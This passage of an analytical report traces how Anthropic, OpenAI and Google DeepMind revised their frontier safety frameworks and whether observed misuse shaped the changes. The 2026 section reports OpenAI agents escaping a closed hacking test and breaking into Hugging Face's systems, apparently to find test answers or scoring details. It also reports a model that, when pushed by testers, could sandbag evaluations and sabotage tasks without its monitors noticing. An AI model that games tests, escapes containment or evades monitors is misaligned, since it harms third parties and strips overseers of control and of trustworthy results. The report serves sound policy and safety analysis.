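| 3.0 | Two AI research thresholds reduced to one | Tests could not settle whether models had crossed set levels | Evaluation |
| 3.0 | Automated research threshold extended to other fields | Rapid progress could threaten international security | Reasoning about threats |
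| 3.1 | Doubling defined as progress in AI, not researchers' productivity | Readers found the wording ambiguous | Experience |
| 3.1 | Replacement of all research staff added as a test | To reflect Anthropic's intent | No reason given |
| 3.3 | Novel weapons test based on replacing a specialist | Scarce expertise is the main barrier | Reasoning about threats |
| 3.3 | Required destruction lowered to the scale of COVID-19 | To track the threat model better | No reason given |
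| 3.3 | Sabotage threshold renamed to refer to misaligned AI, apparently as a terminology change | None | No reason given |
| 3.4 | AI progress must also be double the fastest past rate | Steady progress may not accelerate; threshold hard to apply | Reasoning about threats; experience |
| **Separate list** | | | |
| 3.0 | Safety arguments replaced lists of controls for future models | Lists proved too rigid | Experience |
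| 3.0 | Roadmap and Risk Reports introduced | Earlier targets and a safeguards report had proved useful | Experience |
| 3.1 | Freedom to pause stated explicitly | Readers found the wording unclear | Experience |
| 3.1 | Process for internal feedback on Risk Reports changed | None | No reason given |
| 3.2 | Long-Term Benefit Trust given more power over outside reviews | None | No reason given |
| 3.3 | Rules for reports on individual models refined | None | No reason given |
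| 3.4 | Fewer staff guaranteed access to unredacted Risk Reports | Sensitive information needs tighter control as the company grows | Reasoning about threats |
| 3.4 | Risk Reports may describe the position up to 30 days earlier | Late updates make thorough reports harder to produce | Experience |
| 3.4 | Redactions must be disclosed | None | No reason given |
| 3.4 | Outside reviewers may divide a report between them | Clarification only | No reason given |

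## OpenAI's framework from the 2023 beta to the second version

In October 2023, OpenAI set up a team to study catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* lists "individualized persuasion" first among these risks, before cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and AI systems that replicate themselves. OpenAI also held a competition for outsiders to propose overlooked ways of misusing its models. Roughly 70 per cent of entrants emphasised persuasion, with scenarios such as online radicalisation and political influence.

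In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. By then it had been publishing reports on influence operations for about a year, so it had plenty of observed misuse to cite.

### The beta of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four domains: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and do AI research. OpenAI rated each domain low, medium, high or critical. It could deploy a model only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if every rating was high or lower.

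OpenAI defined the persuasion levels by the kind of human persuasion that a model could make almost free. At the low level, a model was about as convincing as a poor article, and at the medium level it matched an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a typical stranger. At the high level, it would match a "country-wide change agent". OpenAI didn't define this term, but it expected that such a model could dramatically affect elections. At the critical level, a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

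OpenAI gave a rationale for every level in all four domains but called its thresholds speculative. The only real attackers it mentioned were "Russian disinformation groups", as an example of people who might work faster with a model's help. It cited no case of this happening, and it published its first threat report two months later.

OpenAI did promise to monitor misuse and use what it found to identify threats that its four domains didn't cover, help rate its models and update its evaluations. In the announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also promised to work with outside parties to "track real-world misuse".

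In an illustrative template for its ratings, OpenAI counted users' behaviour as evidence about a model's risk. Under persuasion, it listed eight tests, such as whether a model's articles changed readers' political views more than human-written ones. Below them was an entry for monitored misuse, recording that only a small share of users (the figure was left blank) used the model for political persuasion and that OpenAI had found no electoral campaigns relying on it. Anthropic has never given misuse such a clear role in its policy.

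These promises concern misuse that OpenAI had yet to find, so they don't count as citations. The beta also required any team proposing a change to the framework to summarise the evidence for and against the change. Neither version 2 nor its announcement includes such a summary, so a team may have cited misuse internally without outsiders knowing.

### Why OpenAI wrote a second version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens with four reasons for the update. Future models would need stronger safeguards, and tests had to keep up with more frequent releases. More companies were building frontier models, so sharing safety work had become more important. Finally, OpenAI and its peers had gained experience.

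OpenAI could have cited misuse as part of its experience when it wrote that the past year had given it "greater clarity on how to prioritize and approach categories of risk". It attributed this clarity to threat modelling, new evaluations, external consultations, outside research and other companies' frameworks, and did not mention its own reports on hackers and propagandists. This general statement does not count as experience of running the policy, because OpenAI did not describe any difficulty in applying the beta's categories.

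In the announcement, OpenAI credited "lessons from the field". This probably means the profession, since OpenAI uses "the broader field" in the framework for other people doing this work, but it could refer to real-world events. Two months earlier, in an update for a summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) had mentioned insights from "real-world testing", which does not refer to misuse.

### Five criteria for tracking a risk

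OpenAI had chosen the beta's domains as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. In version 2, a risk must meet five criteria before OpenAI makes it a Tracked Category:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** evaluations can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
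- **Net new:** without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) could not produce the outcome at that scale, for that attacker or at that cost.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI wrote that Meta's framework had partly informed the criteria. This counts under competition, politics or law, though only loosely, because OpenAI was borrowing an idea rather than reacting to a rival. The second version also defined severity more precisely than the beta, which had referred only to "many individuals". OpenAI wanted the most severe risks to get attention in proportion to their size, which is too general to count as a reason.

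The criteria make the framework narrow. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, and finds that OpenAI prioritises three of the catalogue's 24 categories for evaluation. The low number makes OpenAI's reasons for each exclusion more important, though it is not a fault in itself, because criteria like these are supposed to exclude most risks.

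### Autonomy, nuclear weapons and unknown risks

OpenAI split model autonomy into several parts. It kept AI self-improvement as a Tracked Category because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities could have severe consequences. It moved self-replication and long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction) to the new Research Categories. It considered the threat models for both immature and wrote that some Research Categories needed more work before anyone could measure them rigorously.

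In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that autonomy was developing quickly and that results from a new benchmark, RepliBench, showed models were close to replicating themselves. He was more comfortable with the decision to move nuclear and radiological risks to the Research Categories. OpenAI explained that decision in more detail, giving one reason about the threat and another about the limits of evaluation. It said that building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, specialised equipment and classified expertise, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

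OpenAI also added Research Categories for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests) and for undermining safeguards. It argued that these abilities could weaken the protections it relied on in other domains. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) quotes Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, describing "very much early glimmers" in this area, which is too vague to count as an evaluation result.

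The second version dropped the beta's search for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified, and the changelog did not mention the removal. OpenAI had promised to look for misuse that revealed new threats as part of this search. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, welcomed the removal because the idea "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". OpenAI did not ignore it entirely, since it had run its competition for outsiders as part of this work.

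Under version 2, OpenAI reviews its Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns "significant new information". Its risk assessments draw on "internal research and signals", but OpenAI did not say whether these include misuse reports. Other developers' frameworks are little better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies and found that most scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

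### Fewer levels and new thresholds

OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This reason counts as experience of running the policy. Medium had been the highest rating at which OpenAI could deploy a model, but the company could express the same limit as "below high".

Still, OpenAI lost a way to show that a risk was growing when it dropped these levels. It had argued in the beta that separate levels would help it get ahead of escalating threats. Mowshowitz regretted the change because the scale had helped outsiders think about how dangerous each model was.

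OpenAI also rewrote the thresholds that remained. In biology, the beta had rated a model high if it helped an expert develop any new threat, because even a weak threat would be an early sign of something catastrophic. Version 2 has no such test at the High level. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* describes the biological thresholds as stronger and clearer. They are clearer, but OpenAI removed a warning sign it had considered important and did not explain why.

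For cybersecurity, a model now reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit attackers, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI argued that this could greatly increase the volume of existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Its threat reports gave examples of what hackers asked its models to do, which would have been useful evidence of where those bottlenecks were. OpenAI cited none of them, so the change counts as reasoning about threats.

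OpenAI changed the threshold for self-improvement from a model's ability to do difficult machine-learning tasks to how much it helps OpenAI's researchers. A model is High if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI reasoned that it would need to have made significant safety investments by then, because AI progress might be starting to accelerate.

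### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI's formal reason for removing persuasion was that its risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI wrote in the framework that it would instead handle persuasion by prohibiting the use of its products to manipulate political views, studying how persuasive its models were, and investigating misuse, including influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as technical standards and state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

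OpenAI linked to its February 2025 threat report when it mentioned its investigations, both there and in the changelog. Its explanation of the removal therefore referred to real misuse. However, OpenAI presented the investigations as another way to handle the risk and did not rely on anything they had found. This is the closest OpenAI came to citing misuse in version 2, but it is a mention rather than a citation.

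The findings would have supported OpenAI's decision, because the campaigns in its 2024 reports had rarely reached real audiences. Anthropic passed up a similar opportunity when it postponed a cyber threshold. Perhaps the people revising OpenAI's framework didn't think of threat reports as evidence for it, but the company's documents don't show whether this is true.

Several outside experts criticised the removal in interviews for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Oren Etzioni, who founded a non-profit that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several policy institutes, argued that persuasion could be existentially dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. None of the critics quoted used OpenAI's misuse reports to argue for keeping persuasion in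 the framework.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks from their frameworks just as their models approached them. The concern had some basis, since Axios reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI could still deploy models at that level, but one level higher it would have needed safeguards to bring the risk back down. The timing suggests that OpenAI may have dropped persuasion because its models were nearing the higher level, but OpenAI did not give this as a reason.

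Others defended the decision. A safety researcher at another organisation told Goldman and Kahn that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation, and that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from AI Lab Watch, which is generally very critical of OpenAI, also supported the removal. Its author was somewhat worried about models that manipulate or deceive, but less worried about models that change people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus.

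### Testing an influence campaign against the criteria

OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails. Its explanation refers to its definition of severe harm, and Agarwal told Axios that the framework's purpose "is to focus on catastrophic risks", so the company may have meant severity. Mowshowitz thought only the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable could explain the exclusion.

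A typical influence campaign from OpenAI's 2024 reports passes part of the plausibility test. It shows that propagandists want to use the models and can, but not how their posts would lead to thousands of deaths. The risk is partly measurable, because OpenAI had been rating models for persuasion, although a test of whether readers change their minds is a weak indicator of catastrophic risk.

The campaign may also be net new, even though governments ran propaganda long before 2021. The criterion includes cost, and a model can write text for almost nothing that once required a paid staff.

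A campaign like this most clearly fails the last criterion, because it changes minds slowly, if at all, and platforms can remove the accounts and expose the people behind them. OpenAI's own bans were a remedy of this kind.

The campaign didn't come close to causing severe harm either, but that criterion requires only a plausible threat model, and OpenAI had already described one. In the beta, OpenAI warned that a model at the critical level for persuasion would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Mowshowitz argued that such harm could also be irremediable, because the people who needed to stop it would have been persuaded not to.

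OpenAI's worst case for persuasion might meet the criteria for a Tracked Category, although the documented campaigns do not. OpenAI kept cybersecurity as a Tracked Category because of its worst cases, even though hackers had also gained little from OpenAI's models by April 2025. OpenAI did not explain why persuasion should be judged differently.

The criteria leave a little room for evidence of misuse. A documented case can make a threat more plausible, but developers detected and stopped most of the cases in their reports, which suggests that a remedy exists. A case's actual effects would meet both the severity criterion and the last criterion only if they were disastrous and either immediate or impossible to reverse.

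Misuse can more easily influence a domain that OpenAI already tracks. In a footnote, OpenAI calls past deployment "an important source of information about existing risks", but notes that harms that have never happened may also require safeguards. It also suggests using the number of jailbreaks found in earlier deployments to judge whether safeguards are robust. AI Lab Watch doubted that the number would reveal much about a sophisticated team that repeatedly broke into a new model.

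### If a competitor releases a dangerous model first

Version 2 allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI reasoned that such a release could raise the risk to the whole world and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

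- the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it;
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI did not claim that any competitor had already done this. The clause is based on a forecast about other companies, so it is classed under competition, politics or law. It is on the main list because it could change what every threshold requires.

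Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause signalled a race to the bottom. AI Lab Watch considered the clause an improvement, mainly because OpenAI would have to admit publicly that it was lowering its standards. Mowshowitz also understood the reasoning but worried that OpenAI could use a weaker competitor as an excuse.

The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it depends on OpenAI's judgment of its competitor. If two companies adopted the same clause, each could claim that the other was less careful and lower its safeguards in turn. Mowshowitz suggested that a trusted third party make the comparison. Stelling and colleagues similarly worried that if companies measure risk relative to their competitors, their standards could weaken together over time.

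The clause depends on what a competitor's model can do and how well its developer protects it. OpenAI does not require the model to have been misused, although misuse would be useful evidence that the world had become more dangerous.

### Changes and stated reasons

Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's changelog because it was incomplete. It omits that OpenAI ended its search for unknown unknowns and its rule to test models whenever effective compute more than doubled. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Goldman and Kahn, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. Version 2 still mentions fine-tuning, but as something to test when attackers would have enough access to fine-tune the model, for example if OpenAI released the weights.

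Version 2 adds thirteen changes to the main list. OpenAI did not cite observed misuse for any of them, and it justified seven at least partly by reasoning about threats.

| Change in version 2 | Stated reason | Category |
|---|---|---|
| **Main list** | | |
| Five criteria for tracking a risk | Partly informed by Meta's framework | Competition, politics or law |
| Severe harm defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries | General purpose only | No reason given |
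| Persuasion removed | Does not fit the criteria; many problems need society-wide solutions | Reasoning about threats |
| Nuclear and radiological risks moved to research | Physical and legal barriers; hard to study outside classified settings | Reasoning about threats; evaluation |
| AI self-improvement separated from model autonomy | Distinct risk of rapid, hard-to-track progress | Reasoning about threats |
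| Long-range autonomy and replication moved to research | Immature threat models; not yet rigorously measurable | Reasoning about threats; evaluation |
| Sandbagging and undermining safeguards added for research | Could weaken other protections | Reasoning about threats |
| Search for unknown unknowns dropped | None | No reason given |
| Low and medium levels dropped | Played no part in operations | Experience |
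| Biological thresholds rewritten | None | No reason given |
| Cybersecurity thresholds rewritten | More attacks could upset the balance with defenders | Reasoning about threats |
| Self-improvement thresholds rewritten | Early acceleration calls for safety investment | Reasoning about threats |
| Safeguards adjustable if a competitor releases a dangerous model | A competitor could raise the overall risk | Competition, politics or law |
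| **Separate list** | | |
| Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | Parallels Anthropic's policy | Competition, politics or law |
| Safeguards no longer judged by repeating capability tests | The old method was flawed | Evaluation |
| Automated tests introduced for frequent releases | Models improve too often for slower methods alone | Experience |
| Testing after each doubling of effective compute dropped | None | No reason given |
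| Testing of fine-tuned models narrowed | Tests should match the attacker's access | Reasoning about threats |
| Safeguards against misaligned models expanded | Models are becoming more agentic | Reasoning about threats |
| Commitment to outside audits of test results weakened | None | No reason given |
| Safety drills given lower priority | Continuous red-teaming is "more durable" | No reason given |

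## OpenAI in 2026: a rewrite announced after its own agents' attack

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was in force in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework and connected the rewrite to the attack. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had cited a real-world incident as a reason for any earlier revision.

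### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and had made them less likely to refuse so that the test would show their full ability. The models escaped the closed test environment, and OpenAI believes they were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's systems. They also gained access to accounts on four other services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems. OpenAI has since taken the prototype out of use.

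METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed the agents' behaviour. METR reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI had first said they were seeking the solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to do well in a test, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

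OpenAI's main conclusion was that security has to keep pace with what models can do. It also wrote that hacking abilities previously seen only in tests also apply in real-world settings. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

In September, OpenAI added that its later tests indicated the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, but it gave no figures. If the company is right, the weak point was its own research environment, where it had deliberately switched those safeguards off.

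### Why the attack does not count as misuse

Nobody at OpenAI wanted to harm Hugging Face, and the models that attacked it were not deployed in that form. The prototype was never meant for release, and customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol only with its protections.

The episode counts as an own-agent incident because the models reached a real company. OpenAI had given them hacking tasks to carry out in a closed environment, much as a company hires red-teamers to attack its own defences. If the models had stayed inside that environment, the episode would count as evaluation.

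Because of this distinction, the attack is useful as evidence about capability but has no bearing on who would misuse a model, why, or what they lack without AI. If agents could break into a technology company without being told to, a criminal with the same models and no safeguards could presumably do so on purpose. OpenAI seems to have had something like this in mind when it wrote that it expected such incidents to become more common as capable models spread.

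One could therefore say that misuse contributed to OpenAI's decision if the term covers all real-world harm from AI models, but not under the narrower definition. OpenAI could have cited misuse in the narrower sense, such as the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, but its August announcement mentions none.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

The other event behind the announcement was a test result. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could no longer rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI based this on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on expert judgment.

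A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark of hacking skill, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training. It built a second test from 20 serious software flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two unreported flaws while taking it. In separate assessments led by experts, Astra broke through the defences of a hardened browser and operating system.

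OpenAI made this finding under the existing framework and changed no threshold, so it isn't part of the count. Like Anthropic when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, OpenAI first acted because it couldn't rule out a danger. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI also based a test of Astra on the Hugging Face attack, though Astra had taken no part in it. The test used the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and added honeypots, decoy targets that a model would attack only if it were trying to cheat. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a known attack, and Astra might behave differently in a situation nobody had anticipated.

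Field evidence can therefore influence OpenAI's decisions without a revision of the framework, and evidence of misuse may do the same. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra responded more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests, some of them drawn from real use of the company's products. Some of those requests were presumably attempts at misuse, but OpenAI used them to check how the model behaves and did not connect them to a threshold.

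### What OpenAI wrote on 18 August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary finding about Astra. It says that these developments, combined with rapid progress in the company's research, "have added urgency" to its work on safeguards. It then describes a series of measures and gives different reasons for each.

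| Measure | Ground that OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| Immediate pause on research runs in which models could execute code or go online | The Hugging Face incident |
| Stronger isolation of research systems | The incident, and models' growing hacking ability |
| Two-week pause in some training of models meant for release | Time to strengthen security and monitoring |
| Hold on the largest planned training run | More evidence of aligned behaviour needed first |
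| Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above | Earlier monitoring had left some runs out |
| Monitoring of everything Astra does with tools | The finding about Astra |
| Strictest security for work on Astra and other hacking models | The finding about Astra |
| Rewrite of the Preparedness Framework | "Signals" from the progress of upcoming models |

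The incident most clearly prompted the measures in the first two rows. Both developments probably contributed to the training pause, although OpenAI later described it as a pause "after" the incident to secure its training systems. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers. Staff who cannot dismiss an alert as false within 30 minutes are expected to stop the job.

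The two passages about the framework do not name the incident. In the first, OpenAI writes that signals from upcoming models warrant a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". In the second, near the end, it promises to revise the framework to bring the new safeguards together across training and deployment, and to better reflect what future models can do and "the environments in which they operate". By "environments", OpenAI may mean the research environment that failed in July, but it could equally mean the tools and access that customers will give future models.

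Press accounts of the announcement disagree on what prompted the rewrite. Constantin wrote that the Hugging Face attack and the finding about Astra had pushed OpenAI into it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* connected the rewrite to models approaching the framework's critical thresholds, and reported that OpenAI did not want its new measures seen as simply a reaction to the breach. By that account, the breach could still have been part of the reason.

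Based on OpenAI's post, the rewrite would count under evaluation, because the finding about Astra and the signals from upcoming models come mostly from tests. It would also count indirectly under own-agent incidents, because the incident made the safeguards more urgent and the rewrite is supposed to bring those safeguards together. A stricter reader could reasonably drop the second category. Even so, this is the closest Anthropic or OpenAI has come to citing a field event as a reason to change its framework.

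OpenAI could have made a stronger argument from the incident. Version 2 requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. GPT-5.6 Sol was at the High level when it took part in the attack, which happened during development work, so the framework required too little at that stage. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all models at Sol's level or above. In practice, this extends some development safeguards to models below Critical, although the framework's text hasn't changed. If a new version makes that rule official, the Hugging Face incident would be the obvious reason to cite.

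### A new framework still to come

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December 2026, so there are no changes to classify. Its posts since August give some idea of what the document might contain, mostly about safeguards.

The most developed idea is the safety case. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) that it should have to document why a major reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) is safe before continuing it. It said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". It's unclear whether this means the next Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

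Some of these practices are already in use. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system called Control Room, which can halt a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Every job that uses a model as an agent must have an approved safety case. By 18 November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. It had decided to train its most capable models without live internet access. OpenAI attributed several of these safeguards directly to the Hugging Face incident, which it said had shown that closed test environments were not enough by themselves. These measures would all go on the separate list, since none of them changes a domain or a threshold.

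OpenAI has said much less about thresholds. The main hint is a proposal that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made on 30 November. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they want developers to agree on limits that nobody may pass without adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They suggest setting common benchmarks by combining other evaluations with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

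Such a threshold would differ from those in version 2, which describe harmful things a model could do or help someone do. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text in general, not its skill with weapons or hacking in particular. The proposal would trigger stronger safeguards when a model's general ability exceeded the developer's ability to monitor it.

OpenAI has test results that could support this idea. Its *Safety overview* reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and less often reveals incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI did not find that Astra did this on its own. Altman and Brockman also gave a competitive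 reason. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, and common limits would let a developer be careful without falling behind. If the proposal became part of the framework on these grounds, it would count under both "evaluation" and "competition, politics or law".

Legal pressure may have more influence on the final text. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged in the lawsuit that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI has a strong interest in answering that allegation. It has since given METR and three other organisations access to its internal models and systems, partly to meet its commitments under a White House accord. OpenAI had promised in August to involve outside organisations as its approach developed. These four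 will assess its models and safeguards but have no stated role in drafting the framework.

It is also unclear who is writing the new version. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Manipulation returns in a legal document

OpenAI published one framework in 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it introduced on 28 May to explain to regulators how its practices meet new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The two apply side by side, so the new framework is not a revision of the old one.

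OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's published framework under California's Senate Bill 53 and a public summary of its safety framework under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, which were much of what OpenAI meant by persuasion when it removed that risk from the Preparedness Framework thirteen months earlier.

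OpenAI seems to have brought manipulation back because of the law. It says it designed the document to meet "baseline legal requirements", and it left the Preparedness Framework's exclusion of persuasion in place. The document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than version 2, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

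OpenAI could also have cited evidence from its own reports on influence operations, and it may well have had those cases in mind when it wrote the definition, but the document names none of them. It calls manipulation a nascent area of risk, which is odd given that OpenAI rated its models for persuasion from 2023 to 2025. If this were a change to the Preparedness Framework, it would count under competition, politics or law.

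The practical effect is small. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for the other three risks, and the upper two tiers for cyberattacks closely follow the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework. Manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and still thinks monitoring after release is a better defence than testing beforehand. Observed misuse is therefore the most natural source of evidence about manipulation, but there is no threshold that OpenAI could change in response.

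Loss of control has tiers, most of them provisional. OpenAI defines the risk to include actions a model takes on its own that would be theft or extortion if a person took them. This definition predates OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face by eight weeks, but it comes close to describing the attack. The tiers depend on what a model can do, such as reliably evade monitors, and an incident does not automatically move a model into a higher tier. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework tracks only self-improvement in this area. If the rewrite adds a domain, it will most likely be loss of control.

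### What may prompt an update

The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives incidents a clearer role than version 2 of the Preparedness Framework does. It requires OpenAI to assess at least once every 12 months whether the document is still adequate. The legal department decides which factors to consider, and the document's examples include changes in the law, model capabilities and industry practice, as well as "other incidents affecting the industry".

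That last phrase covers a campaign like GTG-1002 as well as an attack by a developer's own agents, and the incident need not involve an OpenAI model. It is only a mention of misuse, because it is a promise about future events, and it doesn't require OpenAI to change a tier after any particular incident. The document is more definite about OpenAI's reports on individual models. Under European law, OpenAI must update a report if it has good reason to think that something, such as a serious incident, has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable.

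When OpenAI makes a material update to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it must publish the changes and its reasons for them in a changelog within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework's changelog left out several changes in 2025, so requiring OpenAI to justify each material change would make its reasons easier to check.

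## Google DeepMind's framework from 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind researchers helped write two studies of how people misuse generative AI, published in June 2024 and March 2025. The company revised its framework once between the two studies and twice after them. None of the three revisions cites either study, and Google DeepMind did not give observed misuse as a reason for any of the changes.

### Seven thresholds from preliminary research

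Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had seven Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) in four domains. Autonomy had one, for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Biosecurity had two, one for helping amateurs develop known biological threats and one for helping experts develop new ones. Cybersecurity had two. Machine-learning research had one for a model that could greatly speed up AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and one for a model that could fully automate it.

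Google DeepMind based these thresholds on what it called "preliminary analyses" of the four domains and gave a short rationale for each. One rationale was that amateurs mostly can't use dangerous biological agents because they don't know which ones would do the most harm or how to obtain them, and that a language model could give them this knowledge. All the rationales are claims about attackers and capabilities, and none cites a case of real-world misuse.

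Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, linked the framework to Google DeepMind's research on evaluations. The company's safety team had built a set of tests, mainly for AI agents, tried them on its best models, and collected predictions about future capabilities from expert forecasters. Dragan and colleagues also wrote that the risks were beyond the reach of current models. They may have cited no misuse because nobody could yet have misused a model in the ways the thresholds describe.

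### Security levels in version 2.0

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described five levels of security for model weights but did not match them to thresholds. Version 2.0 (2025) matched security levels to thresholds using the RAND scale, recommending level 2 for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI progress, and level 4 for models that fully automate AI research.

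Google DeepMind argued in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that anyone who obtains the weights can remove most safeguards, and that the uncontrolled spread of models that automate AI research could leave society unable to adapt. It chose a lower security level for cyberattacks because defenders might improve as fast as attackers, and because stricter security would slow innovation. The company reasoned about threats but did not refer to Google's threat reports, which could have supplied evidence about what attackers were gaining.

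In version 2.0, Google DeepMind also added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because safeguards at one company do little for society if the rest of the industry lacks them. Like OpenAI's clause about competitors, this condition counts under competition, politics or law and goes on the main list. The company removed it in version 3.0 without explanation, although it still argues that the safeguards work only if the whole industry adopts them.

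In version 2.0, Google DeepMind replaced its four deployment levels with one procedure for every misuse threshold. Staff develop safeguards, write a safety case, have it approved before general release, and keep it up to date afterwards. One of the old levels aimed to keep the number of incidents below a set amount. Version 2.0 drops this target but recommends periodically reviewing safeguards in light of "related misuse or misuse attempt incidents". It mentions these incidents only in general terms and names none.

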